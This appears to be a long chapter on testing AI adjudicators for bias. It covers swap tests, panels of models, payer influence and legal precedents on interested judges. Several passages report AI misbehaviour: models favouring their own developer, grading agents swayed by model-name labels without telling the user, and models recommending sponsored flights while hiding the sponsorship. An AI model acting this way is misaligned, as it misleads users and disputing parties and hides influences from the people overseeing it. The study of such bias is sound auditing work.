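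An experiment with real disputes shows why this distinction matters. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges to Kleros, a dispute service that uses randomly selected members of the public as jurors. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, who all work at Kleros, describe giving 99 of these cases to language models, with the same instructions and decision rules the human jurors received.

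ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' total. The team then gave the same cases to the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. Its rulings matched those of Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Ten rulings switched from favouring the consumer to favouring the company, and one switched the other way.

| Model | Consumer wins | Company wins | Company's win rate |
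|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 | 95% |

Could the change of version have produced a ten-to-one split by chance? If the two versions had the same tendencies, each case that changed would be equally likely to move in either direction, like a coin toss. The 88 unchanged cases drop out of the calculation because they have no direction. The probability that 11 tosses come out at least as lopsided as ten to one, in either direction, is

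$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{10} + \binom{11}{11}}{2^{11}} = \frac{24}{2048} \approx 0.012$$

So chance would produce a split like this about once in 85 such comparisons. The gap between ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 is also unlikely to be chance. The article doesn't report how many consumer wins the two share. If they share none, the split is 14 to 3, and $p$ is about 0.013. Any overlap would make $p$ smaller.

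The test shows that the lean changed, but it can't show which version was right because there were no known correct answers for the 99 cases. The jurors may have been too generous to consumers.

Ast, George and Dean read the reasoning in the cases that flipped and concluded that Opus 4.8 applied the burden of proof more strictly. In one case, a user disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking them to the charge. Opus 4.7 found the evidence of fraud strong enough to rule for the user. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the user still had to prove the claim. It judged a data breach at a third party more likely than a failure by Lemon. Ast, George and Dean attribute the one ruling that flipped in the consumer's favour to the same strictness.

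That last point is some evidence that the rule is even-handed, though one case is very weak evidence. Two features of the reasoning look less neutral. First, Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, which has nothing to do with the burden of proof. Courts in many countries read unclear terms in standard contracts against the party that wrote them. Second, only Lemon could have had the authentication records in the card case. A rule that the user must prove fraud from documents the company holds will favour the company however evenly the system applies it. US law on electronic payments avoids this by making the bank prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

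The three authors have a stake in the result, because Kleros sells decisions by large, randomly chosen juries and competes with AI adjudicators. But they have published the data, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### The model version as a procedural choice

Parties to an arbitration put a lot of effort into choosing the arbitrator, because different arbitrators decide the same case differently. Wolters Kluwer's writers expect parties to fight over the choice of model in the same way. A company that knows which version favours it has a reason to name that version in its standard terms. But naming a version doesn't settle the choice for long, because developers decide when to replace and withdraw models.

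From Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the consumers' win rate fell by almost two thirds, even though the new version reproduced 89% of the old verdicts. An operator that checked only agreement might approve the change, since repeated runs of the same model can differ almost as much as the two versions did. Customers who complained a week apart could then face different standards of proof without any change in the published rules.

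An operator should therefore treat a new model version as it would a new judge. It can record the exact version in every ruling and keep that version for any case already under way. Before switching, it can rerun a few hundred old cases, count the rulings that change in each direction and show both sides the result. Ast, George and Dean also propose lists of approved models and a right to challenge a model whose record suggests imbalance. A challenge would need published figures, since a single consumer with a $60 claim is unlikely to collect the data.

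### Who is speaking

Critics of AI fact-checking raise political bias most readily, but it is hard to measure. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites a finding by Renault and colleagues that AI assistants on X rate posts by Republicans as less accurate. This could reflect bias, or the posts that users ask about could differ in accuracy. Suppose 40% of the challenged posts from one party and 20% of those from the other are false, and a system judges 90% of each party's posts correctly, whether they are true or false. It will call 42% of the first party's posts false and 26% of the second party's. The 16-point gap could be mistaken for prejudice, even though the system makes mistakes at the same rate for both parties.

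A tester can calculate, separately for each party's statements, how often the model judges true statements false and how often it judges false statements true. Or the tester can keep the statement the same and change only the speaker. Earlier audits did this with the speaker's party, gender or nationality, and AlDahoul and Zaki report that each can shift a model's judgement of identical words.

For their own experiment, they took 800 claims that PolitiFact had already rated and attributed each to the same invented person, who was a line cook or warehouse lead in some versions and an accountant or executive in others. In October 2026 they put these to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None treated the people in lower-status jobs with more suspicion, and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated them with slightly less, by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. But all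 seven were more suspicious of a poster with two earlier posts rated false. That may be sensible, but a newspaper with a poor record can still be right about the claim in dispute, so the operator should decide whether to include past rulings in the file.

Training can give a model a bias that its makers did not intend. AlDahoul and Zaki compared two open models that started from the same base. The one trained with a recipe called Tülu-3 came to doubt lower-status speakers more, by less than one percentage point, while the one Meta trained did not. A buyer therefore can't infer much about one product from an audit of a related one.

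Official sources have a larger effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed on a fact about a fictional person, building or company, such as a company's founding date. Both versions were equally plausible, so the named source was the only reason to choose between them. The models generally favoured a government agency over a newspaper, and a newspaper over a private person or social media user. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Even when they could say that the question couldn't be answered, most models chose a side in the majority of cases.

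People would often rank these sources in the same order, and in the care-home case it seems right to trust the inspector's letter over gossip. Deference becomes bias when the model trusts the official source more than that source's record justifies. If the inspector had written that the home had received no other warnings, a model might accept this over the employee's account, although an inspector could not know what an engineer said to the manager in a corridor.

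Schuster and colleagues also found that models could favour a claim from a weak source over one from a strong source if they saw the weak source's claim more than once. A party can exploit this by making the same assertion in a letter, a witness statement and a summary. An operator can reduce the risk by having software list each assertion once, with its original source. The models tested were fairly small, and the newest dated from early 2025, so current systems need to be tested separately.

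Hu and colleagues ran the widest study of party identity in court cases. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast, to produce 177,100 versions. On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases, and 14 of 15 models showed statistically significant bias overall. The biases tended to match those that researchers had found in human courts. Where a defendant's sex made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants with rural household registration tended to receive longer ones.

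The 15% probably overstates how much these details matter, because the same model can give different sentences when given the same file twice, and any difference in months counted as a change. The evidence of bias is stronger, since chance alone wouldn't push so many details consistently in one direction. More accurate models were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that models which learn to predict the sentences courts impose also learn the courts' prejudices. An operator who measures accuracy by agreement with past human decisions could therefore end up choosing the most biased model because it has the best score.

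### How each side presents its case

One party's case has to come first in the file, and in tests of older models, order alone often decided which of two answers won. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how much of this effect remains. They swapped the order of two answers and counted the changed verdicts, then subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt again. After this subtraction, the swap changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, the two older models. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed at most six in 100.

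Other recent results are less reassuring. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when judges had to choose between two summaries, reversing the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the more accurate judges were much less sensitive to order, but one of the strongest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

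The age of the judges may explain part of the difference, since some of those in the two papers, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025. The cases probably matter too. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was supposed to be better, but the disputes that reach an adjudicator are often close. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that order has stopped mattering.

The skill of the advocate can also affect who wins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Ireland on which the human judges had split. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for each side of each appeal. The arguments were then drawn at random, so that every advocate was equally likely to have the better case. If the judge looked only at the merits, the strongest advocate would beat the weakest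 in half of trials, but it won between 63% and just over 90%, depending on the judge. The range was roughly 65% to 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges.

Some of this is proper, because a judge ought to respond to a good argument. But it favours whoever can afford the better advocate, and a care-home owner who writes his own submission may face a newspaper's lawyers. A low figure is not always a good sign either. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge that picks whichever argument comes first will also seem immune to advocacy.

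GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five of the 2026 judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues marked down a better answer when it contained padding. The penalty may hurt people without lawyers, who tend to include everything. Emotional tone still swayed the new models, and so did an invented citation attached to the better answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), human readers preferred the version with headings and lists 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

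Operators can remove much of this before the model reads anything by using a form that asks both sides the same questions, sets the same word limit and strips out formatting. Tone is harder to remove, because a rewrite that makes an angry witness sound calm may lose something he meant.

### Text written by an AI system

If the newspaper drafts its submission with a chatbot and the owner writes his own, the newspaper may gain an advantage unrelated to the facts. Laurito and colleagues (2025) showed that language models tend to choose a product description written by a model over one written by a person. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed their data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found that models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time.

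Researchers disagree about the narrower claim that a model especially favours its own text. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models score one another's answers to 596 prompts, with trained human raters as the benchmark. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, and also favoured models from the same company. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such effect, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

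Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies of self-preference mostly measured models' failure to recognise wrong answers. A model that got a maths problem wrong will often prefer its own wrong answer to a right one, but because it can't solve the problem, it may be just as likely to prefer anyone else's wrong answer. To check, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose it over the right one. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared.

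The remaining tenth was uneven. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time, still 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. In the Laurito data, Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own text. The estimated preference was 1.9 points, and Żatuchin would almost certainly have detected one of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the question is relevant to its business.

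The control that Roytburg and colleagues added is the better design, because *Play Favorites* adjusts for the quality of each answer but not for whether the judge could have answered the question itself. Self-preference probably exists in some models and is much smaller than early reports suggested. Every model in these three studies is at least a generation old, however, and none of them was judging a dispute. (Whether a model goes easy on the company that built it is a separate question, about who pays.)

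AI judges' shared preference for AI-written text affects the parties more than any preference a judge has for its own model's text. The gap between GPT-4's success with models and its success with people was 41 to 59 points, many times larger than any plausible effect of a model favouring its own text. Switching the judge from Claude to Gemini because the newspaper used Claude would therefore achieve little. Offering both sides the same drafting assistant would probably help more, and would also narrow the gap in how well they argue their cases.

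### Whether a panel of models cures bias

Wolters Kluwer's authors think the most important remedy is a tribunal of several models, perhaps dozens, which would average out their individual leanings. The arithmetic looks promising at first. If five models are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.94$$

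Suppose that all five models are wrong on the same 10% of cases, perhaps because they give too little weight to unnamed sources. To keep each model's overall accuracy at 80%, each must be right on 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%, of the remaining cases. The majority is then right on 98.8% of those cases and none of the shared 10%, so its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.988, or about 89%. The rate of wrong rulings has almost doubled, from 6% to 11%, although each model is as accurate as before.

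The effect on bias is worse than the effect on accuracy. Suppose the shared mistakes all favour the company, while the rest fall evenly on both sides. In 1,000 cases:

| | One model | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rulings | 200 | 110 |
| Wrongly favour the company | 150 | 105 |
| Wrongly favour the consumer | 50 | 5 |
| Share of mistakes that favour the company | 75% | 95% |

The panel makes fewer mistakes than before, including fewer that hurt consumers. But voting mostly removes the scattered mistakes, which had hurt both sides, and leaves nearly all the shared ones. The panel now wrongly rules against consumers 105 times and against the company only five times.

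Real models share many mistakes, and those mistakes can favour one answer. All nine models in Kohli's panel were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. In about half of these, the models wrongly said that two sentences contradicted each other, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member, and would have been right about 94% of the time if the mistakes had been unrelated. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli used the right answers to train them.

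Choosing more varied models helps less than one would hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family, prompt style and the random starting point of training did not explain the shared mistakes. Different models can also react alike to presentation. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, some emotional rewrites changed the rulings of almost every judge, and others changed almost none. If an angry submission counts against a party with one panel member, it will often do so with the rest.

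In the Lemon cases, for example, a panel of ChatGPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would have needed two votes to rule for a consumer. The two versions of Claude both ruled for the consumer in four cases, and ChatGPT could have supplied a second vote in at most three more. The panel would have ruled for consumers in four to seven of the 99 cases, at most half as many as Opus 4.7 did. That would be an improvement if Opus 4.7 was too generous, but not if the other two models were too strict, because they would have outvoted the only model that wasn't.

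Disagreements among a panel's models can still identify cases for a person to examine. But an operator that advertises a panel as a safeguard against bias should publish how many of the panel's errors favour each side, as it would for a single model. This applies to services such as Objection, which uses five models.

### How to run a swap test

A swap test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the verdict changes. A critic can run it on real disputes even when nobody knows the truth.

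1. **Choose one feature.** It might be the parties' names, the order of their submissions, the job title of a witness or the style of the writing. Write down in advance what the rules say about it. Swapping the names in the care-home case should change nothing, but swapping who made the claim may properly change the result, because the burden of proof moves too.

2. **Build the twin cases.** Copy each file and exchange only that feature, everywhere it appears. A file that calls the company "Lemon" in the heading and leaves its old name in an email is not a clean swap. Include plenty of close cases, since those are the ones an irrelevant detail can tip.

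3. **Run the original twice and the twin once.** Keep the model version and settings fixed. The two runs of the original show how often the verdict changes for no reason.

4. **Count the flips and subtract the noise.** Suppose, in an invented test of 300 cases, that 27 verdicts (9%) change when the company's name moves to the other side, and nine (3%) change on a plain rerun. The swap accounts for about six points.

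5. **Sort the flips by direction.** If 14 of the 27 favour whichever side has the company's name and 13 go against it, the system is unstable but not visibly biased. If 21 favour it and six don't, the coin-toss calculation gives a $p$ of about 0.006, which is strong evidence of a lean.

6. **Check that the test was large enough.** Five flips in the same direction give a $p$ of 0.06, so even a completely one-sided result needs at least six flips to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. If a swap changes only 2% of verdicts, that means 300 cases or more. A clean result from 40 cases is almost worthless.

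To find out whether a lean like the one in Opus 4.8 comes from the burden of proof, the operator should repeat the test separately for well-documented and thinly documented cases, and for cases in which the company makes the claim.

Swapping the parties' names won't reveal every bias. If companies win because they keep better records, for example, the tester has to compare how often the system wrongly rules against each side in cases with known answers.

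An operator could also use the swap to correct for order effects, by running every case in both orders and accepting only verdicts that stay the same, but this discards some correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* found that it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on a set of questions where one answer was clearly better. This filtering can also favour one side in a dispute. If the operator records a case whose verdict changes as "insufficient evidence", the side with the burden of proof, such as a consumer, loses because the model is sensitive to order. Sending that case to a person would be fairer.

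## Checking what the payer can influence

Payer influence is any way the party funding an adjudicator can skew its cases, evidence or rulings, and much of it happens outside the model. A swap test shows whether a system treats both sides alike once it has their documents, but it can't detect an advantage that one side bought before the documents arrived or after the ruling. Suppose a care-home trade association pays for the tribunal that hears the lift dispute. Even if the model weighs every file evenly, the association might choose which newspaper stories to challenge, hire the investigator and advertise only the rulings its members win.

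### Where money can enter

| Channel | How it might work in the care-home dispute | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | The association challenges only stories that hurt its members | Paying party |
| Evidence-gathering | An investigator on the association's payroll searches hard for the owner's documents and briefly for the paper's | Paying party or operator |
| Choice of model | The operator picks a version that tends to rule for companies | Operator, from the versions the developer offers |
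| System prompt | An instruction gives little weight to unnamed sources | Operator |
| Publicity | The tribunal announces findings of "false" and files the rest away | Operator, sometimes the paying party |
| Repeat business | The association will send 300 more cases if it likes the results | Paying party |
| Ownership | An investor in care homes owns part of the operator | Owners of the operator or developer |

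A developer such as OpenAI trains the model and decides when to withdraw a version, so it can affect every tribunal that uses the model, though it usually doesn't know that a particular dispute exists. An operator runs only one tribunal but controls nearly everything there, including the prompt and the search sources. A paying party can't rewrite the prompt, but it can influence the operator by bringing cases, supplying evidence and threatening to take its cases elsewhere. These roles can overlap. Elon Musk controls the company that develops and operates Grok, and he is also the subject of many posts that users ask Grok to check.

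Choosing cases and choosing what to publicise are powerful in combination. Suppose a system wrongly calls 6% of true statements false. A company that challenges 20 true stories about itself, with unrelated mistakes, will win at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 0.71$$

If the company can publicise that win and keep its 19 losses quiet, readers will learn only that a tribunal found the newspaper wrong. Testing the model would reveal only its 6% error rate, which the operator may already have published.

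An operator can also help a customer, less visibly, through its choice of model. In the Kleros experiment, a change of model version was enough to eliminate most of the consumers' wins. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* puts the bias from padding an answer at 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for a stronger model family. An operator that switches to a cheap model to save money may therefore accidentally favour whichever party files the most pages.

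### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the clearest evidence that payment changes findings of fact comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure emissions and report to the regulator, but the plant chooses and pays them.

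This system had formal safeguards. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the readings would have cost more than that, so some auditors had presumably skipped them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They drew half the plants at random for a scheme with four parts:

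1. The scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Auditors in the new scheme were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. The result held among auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time, so the scheme had not simply attracted more honest firms. Plants in the scheme also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

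Every plant in the scheme got all four parts, so the experiment can't show which part caused the effect. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped in the second year. Anyone who copies only the flat fee is guessing that it would have worked alone.

The back-checks are also hard to copy for AI adjudicators. An agency can measure a chimney again two weeks later, but nobody can repeat the conversation beside the lift. Checking an AI adjudicator means investigating the dispute a second time, and two careful investigators may disagree. Auditors in Gujarat tended to put false readings just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a spotless result. An operator that wants to please a customer has the same reason to favour that customer in close cases rather than obvious ones, so a checker should sample the close cases more heavily.

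### The National Arbitration Forum

The National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company, used to arbitrate large numbers of American credit-card debts. The state's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it on July 14, 2009. She alleged that the Forum called itself impartial while persuading card companies to name it in their customer contracts, according to Claims Journal's *Minnesota AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Firm* (2009). ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties* reports that she also alleged that hedge funds with ties to Axiant, a large debt collector, owned a stake in the Forum through an entity that hid the connection. If so, the same investors had an interest in both the party bringing the claims and the body deciding them.

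The Forum left the consumer arbitration business within days. MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009) describes an agreement covering credit-card and other consumer debts nationwide. The Forum denied the allegations and kept its other work, including internet domain-name disputes, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009). A later court opinion by Judge Kloppenburg confirms that the case ended in a consent judgment, so no trial tested the allegations.

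In its defence, the Forum said that lenders won 93.8% of debt cases in arbitration and over 96% in court. These figures can't show that its arbitrators were fair, because most people whom a card company pursues probably owe the money, and many never respond. Suppose that 90 of every 100 consumers don't respond and the lender wins all those cases. If a fair arbitrator would give the lender five of the ten contested cases, the lender's overall win rate would be 95%. A biased arbitrator who gave it eight would raise that rate to only 98%. An operator that reports win rates should therefore report contested cases separately.

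Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who arbitrated for the Forum, told Congress that she was taken off a card company's remaining cases after ruling against it. Her account illustrates how repeat customers can influence results without telling any arbitrator how to rule. If they can drop arbitrators who rule against them, the arbitrators who remain will be the ones they like.

### Do repeat players win because they return?

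A repeat player is a party that appears before the same adjudicator many times and so matters to the adjudicator's income. Lisa Bingham reported in 1997 that employees did worse in arbitration against employers who used it repeatedly. Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) examined several thousand employment cases that the American Arbitration Association administered between 2003 and 2007. Employees won 31.6% of decided cases against employers who appeared once and 16.9% against those who appeared more than once.

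Even an impartial arbitrator would rule more often for employers with many cases. These employers are usually large and can afford personnel departments that keep records, lawyers who know the procedure, and internal complaints schemes that settle the strongest claims before anyone files them. The gap therefore doesn't prove that arbitrators favour repeat customers.

Colvin therefore also looked at cases in which the same employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once. Employees won 12.0% of those cases, compared with 23.4% of the rest. This comparison tests more directly whether arbitrators reward those who hire them, but employers who meet an arbitrator twice are likely to be the largest. They may also have learned which arbitrators suit them, in which case the arbitrators need not have changed their behaviour.

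Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018) found good evidence for that last explanation in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, which covers about 9,000 disputes between investors and securities firms. Both sides choose from a randomly generated list, so the firms can't control who is on it. Arbitrators with a record of favouring the industry were still about 40% more likely to be chosen. Firms deal with many arbitrators and remember their records, whereas most investors have only one dispute.

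A language model has no income to protect, so it has no reason of its own to reward a returning customer, but its operator does. If a company accounts for a third of the operator's revenue, the operator can please it by continuing to use the model version it likes, without changing any ruling. An advantage of AI adjudicators is that critics can test for this by rerunning old disputes on the versions the operator rejected and measuring how the company's results change. Colvin could not run such an experiment.

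### When an interest disqualifies a judge

Courts can overturn a ruling without proof that money changed it. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor had tried Ed Tumey for possessing alcohol during Prohibition. The mayor received $12 in costs for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal, and the village kept part of the fines. He convicted Tumey and fined him $100. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, regardless of the strength of the evidence against Tumey, because such an arrangement would tempt an average judge to forget the burden of proof.

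The court extended this reasoning in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972). The mayor gained nothing personally, but he was responsible for the village's finances, and fines from his court supplied a large share of its income.

*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal* (2009) concerned a party that had helped choose a judge in its own case. A West Virginia jury had ordered Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court, which was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin refused to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict.

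The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he should have stepped aside. It asked whether the spending created a serious risk of bias by objective standards, given its size, its apparent effect on the election and the expected appeal, and did not find that he was actually biased. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that nobody would know how much money was too much, and listed 40 questions the majority had left unanswered.

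An operator that earns a bonus when the complainant wins is in the same position as the mayor in *Tumey*. One that relies on repeat business is closer to the mayor in *Ward*, since no single ruling earns it money but its budget depends on satisfied customers. *Caperton* would cover a company that pays for a tribunal's launch while the company's own dispute is waiting to be heard there. Like *Mathews*, these decisions don't bind a private tribunal. In arbitration, US law relies more on disclosure. The Supreme Court set aside an award in *Commonwealth Coatings* (1968) because the neutral arbitrator had not disclosed that one party had paid him about $12,000 for consulting work over several years.

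### A press council that publishers pay for

The publishers that IPSO judges also fund it. They pay a levy to the industry-run Regulatory Funding Company, which passes the money to IPSO. A newspaper doesn't pay less for winning a complaint, so the levy, like Gujarat's central pool, keeps payment separate from rulings.

Publishers have more control over IPSO's pool than the Gujarat plants had over theirs. The plants had no say over the auditors' fees, whereas publishers, who are one side of every dispute, supply IPSO's whole budget, and complainants as a group have no part in negotiating it. Publishers can also threaten to leave. Northern & Shell, which then owned the Daily Express, stopped funding IPSO's predecessor, the Press Complaints Commission, in January 2011, and the Commission stopped handling complaints about the company's papers. IPSO's membership contracts last for a set number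 of years, which makes a sudden exit harder, but a publisher can still bargain when the term ends.

The independent majority on IPSO's Complaints Committee gives some protection against this pressure, because its members decide individual complaints and don't depend on one newspaper for their fees. But the pressure would probably still affect how much IPSO spends on investigations or how readily it opens one on its own initiative. The Press Recognition Panel has criticised IPSO for never launching a standards investigation. That record fits this pattern, although it could have other explanations.

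Impress avoided depending on large publishers, but much of its early money came, through a trust, from the family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the News of the World in 2008. Although the arrangement kept Mosley at a distance from decisions, newspapers he had criticised were unlikely to see his money as neutral. A levy on both sides would be fairer in principle, but people would then have to pay to complain. A scheme may therefore reasonably charge the richer side for nearly everything, as EU rules do for many disputes over social media posts, and protect the adjudicator's budget in some other way.

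### Models and the companies that make them

A model's developer has a reputation to protect even when none of its customers is involved in the dispute. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models on 206 news stories, each of which reflected badly on one of the seven companies that had made the models. The 25 prompts included questions about whether the story was accurate, whether its author was fair and whether to boycott the company. Other models rated how favourably each answer treated the company on a scale from 1 to 5.

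Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were when the story was about their own maker. They corrected for models that are generous to every company and for stories that all models treat gently. On their scale, 0 means no partiality and 1 means the maximum possible. xAI's models scored 0.148, which is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. DeepSeek's scored 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Alibaba, Google and Meta showed no significant partiality. The newest models from the other four companies were the least partial, either because they have improved or because they are better at detecting when they are being tested.

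Anthropic's models were also more likely to question whether a story was true when it was about Anthropic. A keyword search flagged such doubts in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. An adjudicator would be seriously flawed if it were quicker to suspect forgery when the evidence embarrassed its maker. However, some of the events happened after the models were trained, which makes doubt about them more reasonable.

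The results were more reassuring for the models that scored the answers. Finke and Casper found no significant tendency to score answers more favourably when the story concerned the scorer's own maker. For each of the four companies whose models had been partial in their answers, the margin of error rules out an equally large effect in their scoring. But a scorer only had to apply a rubric to another model's answer, not decide whether the accusation was true. The partiality appeared when models answered users who asked whether an article was accurate, a task closer to what an adjudicator does.

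Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models from different developers differ in how their answers change when their own developer is involved. They asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models gave about the same answer whichever company it was, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The paper's tasks are a poor basis for ranking the models, because the researchers developed most of them by trying them on Claude first.

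In another task, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer, and asked only for relevant research papers. One paper, on how employees can reshape their jobs, makes the duller offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when accepting the offer meant leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant in both cases. A ruling could be biased in the same way if every citation were accurate but the selection favoured one side.

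The same study tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as graders. Each had to pick the best of four answers, all written by one model but labelled with the names of four different models. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the label "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and "gpt-4o" 26%. Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on a set of general questions but not on the proofs. Neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choice.

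On the general questions, asking for a fair assessment removed the effect in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Operators should take company names out of the file whenever the dispute doesn't need them, but if the dispute is about an AI company, the model may still recognise the company from the facts. Using a rival's model avoids one conflict of interest but creates another, because the rival may gain from a ruling against its competitor.

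Finke and Casper don't know what causes the partiality. A company may train it into a model deliberately, it may follow from training choices made for other reasons, or a model may develop it independently. A losing party has the same grievance in each case, but the cause matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because reading the operator's prompt won't reveal anything the model learned in training.

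### What a sponsor's instruction can do

An operator can bias a model with one sentence in the system prompt. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the models. When a user asked for a recommendation, each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an alternative that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

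In a second test, the user asked to book a flight that wasn't sponsored. Models often mentioned the sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they didn't disclose that it was sponsored 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so someone checking only for factual errors would have passed every answer.

When the prompt told models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. A request from the user worked much better. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the other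 two.

An operator could borrow this idea by requiring the model to set out each side's evidence in a fixed table before it reaches a verdict. The operator shouldn't expect the same 1% result, because two flights differ mainly in price, which a table makes obvious, but a table can't show how much weight an unnamed employee's account deserves.

A model can also lean towards a customer without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The cut would raise short-term income, and in some versions it would also secure the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. Two sentences in the system prompt told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version also told it to be objective.

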